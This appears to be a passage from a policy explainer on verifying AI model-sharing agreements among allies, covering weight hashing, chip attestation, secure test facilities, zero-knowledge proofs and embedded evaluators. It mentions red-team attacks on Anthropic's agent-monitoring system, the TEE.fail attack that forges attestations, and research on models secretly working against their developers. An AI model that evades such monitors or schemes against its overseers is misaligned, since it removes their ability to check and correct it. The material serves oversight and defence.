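Britain has also been making agreements with other allies. On 12 November Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office). In it, the ministers commit to explore sharing good practice in security, testing and evaluation, and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement is not legally binding.

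Britain's arrangement with Norway is narrower than the British–American agreement of 2024 because it does not mention sharing access to models. Norway could learn how AISI designs a test and perhaps what it found, but would still need a developer's permission to run the test. Much of AISI's knowledge comes from American companies that give it access voluntarily, so those companies may have some say over what it shares. Britain made similar arrangements with Australia and Germany earlier in 2026.

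Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer by September, has a more ambitious plan for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. LBC reported that he told the UN General Assembly Britain could be an "honest broker" and help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI. The G20 includes China and Russia, so its members are unlikely to exchange sensitive tests. They might agree on less sensitive matters, such as what counts as an incident or how to describe a test result.

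Trump prefers to let American developers regulate themselves and has resisted binding rules. Burnham would therefore have to persuade a government that can ask developers to shut AISI out again, which may limit how hard Britain is willing to push.

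## How allies can check that a sharing agreement is kept

No technical method could have stopped Washington from asking American developers to shut out British testers in September 2026. But while a sharing agreement lasts, each side may want proof that the other is keeping its promises. An ally may need to check four claims:

- The recipient is storing the weights as it promised.
- Nobody has made a further copy.
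- The model that the ally tested is the one the developer is using or selling.
- A safety result that one side reported is true.

Proving that no secret copy exists is harder than checking a server, a model or an experiment. Inspectors can examine those directly, but they can't search every place where somebody could hide a one-terabyte drive. Copying also leaves the original file in place and unchanged, so inspecting the original won't reveal that a copy was made.

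### Security audits

In a security audit, the two sides first agree on requirements, such as those of a RAND security level. Auditors then inspect the site, read its records, interview staff and try to break in. An audit can show that the promised protections existed while the auditors were there, but not that they stayed in place afterwards. It is also reliable only if the site's owner has disclosed every system that holds the weights.

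The cost depends on the size of the site and its staff, not on the size of the model. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out two exercises of this kind in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These exercises tested the monitoring of agents, not protection against the theft of weights, but they suggest that a very small team can find weaknesses quickly.

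Ordinary security audits are well established, but audits of protection against the most capable states are still immature because the standard for RAND's top security level is in its first revision.

An auditor is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

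### Committing to a set of weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and almost any change to the file changes the number. Before testing begins, a developer can give an ally the hash of a model's weights, which cryptographers call a commitment. Anyone who later has access to the weights can compute the hash again and check that the weights have not changed.

Suppose a toy model has four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. An ally multiplies the first weight by 31, adds the second, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder. It then repeats these steps with that remainder and the next weight until it has used every weight.

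| Step | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 31 + 7 = 379 | 379 |
| 2 | 379 × 31 + 30 = 11,779 | 812 |
| 3 | 812 × 31 + 5 = 25,177 | 252 |

The hash is 252. If the developer changes the third weight from 30 to 31, the hash becomes 283, which does not match the number it gave the ally. This toy function is easy to cheat, because the weights 12, 7, 29 and 36 also give 252. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. To prepare two models with the same hash, a developer would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸, far more than any computer could make.

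Hashing a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so the process is quick even for very large models. The software is also mature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models, which lets users confirm where a model file came from and that nobody has altered it.

A hash shows only whether two files are identical. If a developer stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save money, the hash changes even if the model behaves almost the same. The same weights can also behave very differently with different safeguards, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A useful commitment therefore has to cover the classifiers, standing instructions and settings as well as the weights.

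### Attestation by chips

An ally that never receives the weights can't compute their hash itself, so it needs to trust whoever does. Some processors can help by attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running:

1. The ally sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, and that software hashes the model's weights.
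3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The ally checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

If an attestation matches the agreed software and weights, a genuine chip was running them at that moment. This assumes that the manufacturer has protected its keys, the agreed software has no serious flaw, and nobody has tampered with the machine. The last assumption is doubtful when the other side owns the building. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which allowed them to forge attestations.

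Attestation slows a model only slightly. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip found that its protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and that it slowed larger models less than smaller ones. But the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Cloud companies already rent out chips that support attestation, but there is little public evidence of governments using it to enforce an agreement with each other.

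Attestation can also make further copies less likely. A developer can send an ally an encrypted copy of the weights and release the key only to chips that prove they are running the agreed software. The ally can then use the model, but its staff never have a readable file to copy. This is probably the best available protection for weights that an ally holds, although someone could still attack the chip successfully or have copied the weights before they were encrypted.

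Developers can also try to trace leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different set of weights. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked copy of its model carried a similar watermark. A watermark helps only if the stolen copy turns up, which a state agency that stole the weights would try to prevent. Further training may also erase the watermark.

### Testing inside a secure facility

In a secure facility, testers work on machines with no outside connection, and guards or staff examine whatever they take out. The testers learn how the model they are given behaves, but they still need a commitment to show that it is the right model. They also have to trust that the machines aren't secretly recording their questions, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass.

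Each side may distrust equipment that the other supplies. Countries faced a similar problem under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the observed country could inspect the plane beforehand or provide its own. For an AI test, the host could offer several identical servers, and the visitors could pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

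A server with eight chips of 180 gigabytes each has 1.44 terabytes of memory, enough to run a one-terabyte model for a small group of testers. The building and the staff are likely to be the main expense. Governments have long used secure rooms for classified work, but it is newer to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the testers at the same time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff who say that in a privately administered test "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A hacking test such as AISI's Zero Energy would be much harder to run this way, because it takes hours and needs a simulated network.

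Such a facility also lets an ally check a safety result by repeating the test. This can catch a false report, but the result may still be misleading even if it was reported accurately. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the settings of the test. OpenAI and AISI reached opposite findings about GPT-6 Astra, and repeating each test exactly could reproduce both.

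### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An AI developer could use one to prove that a particular answer came from the weights it had committed to, while keeping those weights private.

The developer first turns the model's arithmetic into a large set of equations and commits to every intermediate number. The ally then picks random challenges, and the developer's replies show that the equations hold. These random checks are much quicker than repeating the work. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and the ally can test a claimed product by multiplying both sides by one random list of numbers. A false product would almost certainly fail this test. The method relies on established cryptography and doesn't require trust in the chip.

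The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo published zkLLM, which could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Running the same pass without a proof takes about a second or less. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for a model with one trillion would take about 19 hours. Proofs may take less time for models that use only part of their weights at a time.

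An ally could reduce the computing time by checking a random sample of answers. If a developer had secretly used a different model for 10% of its answers, proofs of 30 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of exposing it. At 19 hours each, the proofs would take one machine about 24 days. The developer would have to commit to all of its answers before the ally chose the sample, since otherwise it could replace the ones it had to prove. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models were still at the research stage in 2025–2026. They also show only which model gave an answer, not whether the answer was safe.

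### Training methods travel in people's heads

All of these techniques depend on weights being stored as a file. A training method may be a few sentences that an engineer remembers, so there may be no file to count, encrypt or delete. If an ally promised to use a shared method in only one project, no chip could detect an engineer drawing on it in another. Even if the method later appeared in a different model, that would not prove a breach, because the ally's staff might have discovered it independently.

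A recipient could prove how it trained a particular model. Under a scheme the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the recipient would save snapshots of the weights during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches to check that each snapshot leads to the next. Rerunning 1% of a $100 million training run would cost roughly $1 million. These checks could show that the stated data and code produced the model, but not that the recipient never used the shared method elsewhere.

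Developers rely on rules about people. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers and outside evaluators have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Such rules can discourage leaks, but nobody can inspect what a person remembers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Some claims need a person to check them, such as a developer's claim that it follows its own safety procedures. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack,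 because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work, but its point about timing is sound.

On 18 September Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, a London AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying for the work, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

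METR received much wider access in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six of its staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public but can't reveal what it had to remove. Faculty and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

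According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic can share architectural details after internal approval if they are important enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

A METR report published on 5 November shows how redactions can limit outside checks. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted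 most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. An ally reading the report has better grounds for belief than the company's word, but can't check the reasoning for itself.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post, quotes the terms at length.

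| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Covers one training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what staff said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
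| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for whether models behave as intended | Lasts six weeks, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

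OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The agreements are still useful, especially because METR can set its own priorities within the training run. But none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and such checks are one of the main reasons to put outsiders inside a company. Apollo's work will take four months, so its full results can't arrive before 2027.

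### Can embedded evaluators report to an ally?

METR, Transluce and Goodfire are American, while Apollo began in Britain and Faculty is based there. An evaluator's location may matter less than the citizenship of its staff. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a similar order would shut out a British evaluator working in the company's office.

A British evaluator doesn't automatically work for the British government. The published terms mostly cover what evaluators may make public, and they don't seem to give anyone a right to take a finding privately to an allied government. AISI is one of METR's funders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but funding METR gives AISI no special right to Anthropic's secrets. AISI would see only the redacted public report unless the developer agreed to show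 it more.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. A confidential report to AISI could provide accountability without making that information public. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority and have legal powers, whereas embedded AI evaluators can stay only as long as the company allows.

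### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about as much as the agency thinks a country might need for a bomb. Seals and cameras help inspectors notice if somebody moves material between visits.

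The accounting used for nuclear material doesn't work for model weights, because copying a model leaves the original intact, so nothing is missing from the inventory as it would be if someone stole plutonium. Making plutonium or enriched uranium also requires large plants, and inspectors can find tiny traces of the material on surfaces years later. Copying a file requires no plant and may leave no trace outside the computers that handled it.

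Nuclear inspectors have had trouble with undeclared activities too. Until 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Member countries responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. That agreement still depends on physical evidence, which is scarcer for AI.

Inspectors can check chips more easily than weights. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and inspectors can count them and measure a data centre's electricity use. But a stolen model can run on a single server, so counting chips is much better at detecting a large new training run than a secret copy.

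The IAEA also inspects under treaties, so a country can't end its obligations as easily as a company can change its policy. A government may reject individual inspectors, much as OpenAI may reject individual assessors. If a government does so repeatedly, the agency can take the matter to its governing board, whereas an AI evaluator has no equivalent body to complain to.

Nuclear powers have tested verification methods together before relying on them. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped later arms control agreements. Allies could first test their checks on an old model whose theft would do little harm. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) say an advantage of voluntary measures is that they can start small and build towards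 formal rules.

### A British test of an American model

If an American developer lets AISI test a new model while the weights stay in the United States, AISI can't leak the weights and there is no British storage site to audit. The developer still needs to know that nobody is using the testers' accounts to distil the model. It can tie each account to a named person and a physical security key, and limit the number of queries and the amount of outgoing data.

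Before the tests, the developer gives AISI a cryptographic commitment for each version AISI will examine, covering the weights, safeguards and settings. AISI may examine several versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes giving outside testers early versions and versions with fewer safeguards. The developer loads the versions onto chips that support attestation, and AISI checks from London that the hashes match the commitments.

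AISI can encrypt its test questions so that only the agreed software can read them, which keeps the developer from training the model to pass. But the developer then can't watch for misuse, and after the accident at AISI in July it would have good reason to object. As a compromise, AISI could keep a complete encrypted log that the developer can open only if something goes wrong. The test machines should also have no route to the internet.

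When the model goes on sale, AISI can ask for attestations from randomly chosen servers that handle customer requests. If the hashes have changed, the developer explains why and AISI repeats some of its tests. Developers don't yet seem to offer these attestations for their public services. Until they do, AISI could keep a few hundred questions private and compare the model's answers before and after release, which would catch a crude substitution but perhaps not a subtle one. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth the extra computation only if AISI distrusted the chips.

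The developer or the American testing centre could check AISI's findings by rerunning a random sample of the tests on the committed version. The parties might still disagree about what the results mean, but they would be discussing the same model.

These steps would not reveal a more capable model that the developer uses internally and never shows to AISI. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on such a model. An embedded evaluator might know about such a model but have no right to tell a foreign government. The sharing agreement could let the evaluator tell AISI, if asked, only whether the developer is using a more capable model that AISI has not tested.
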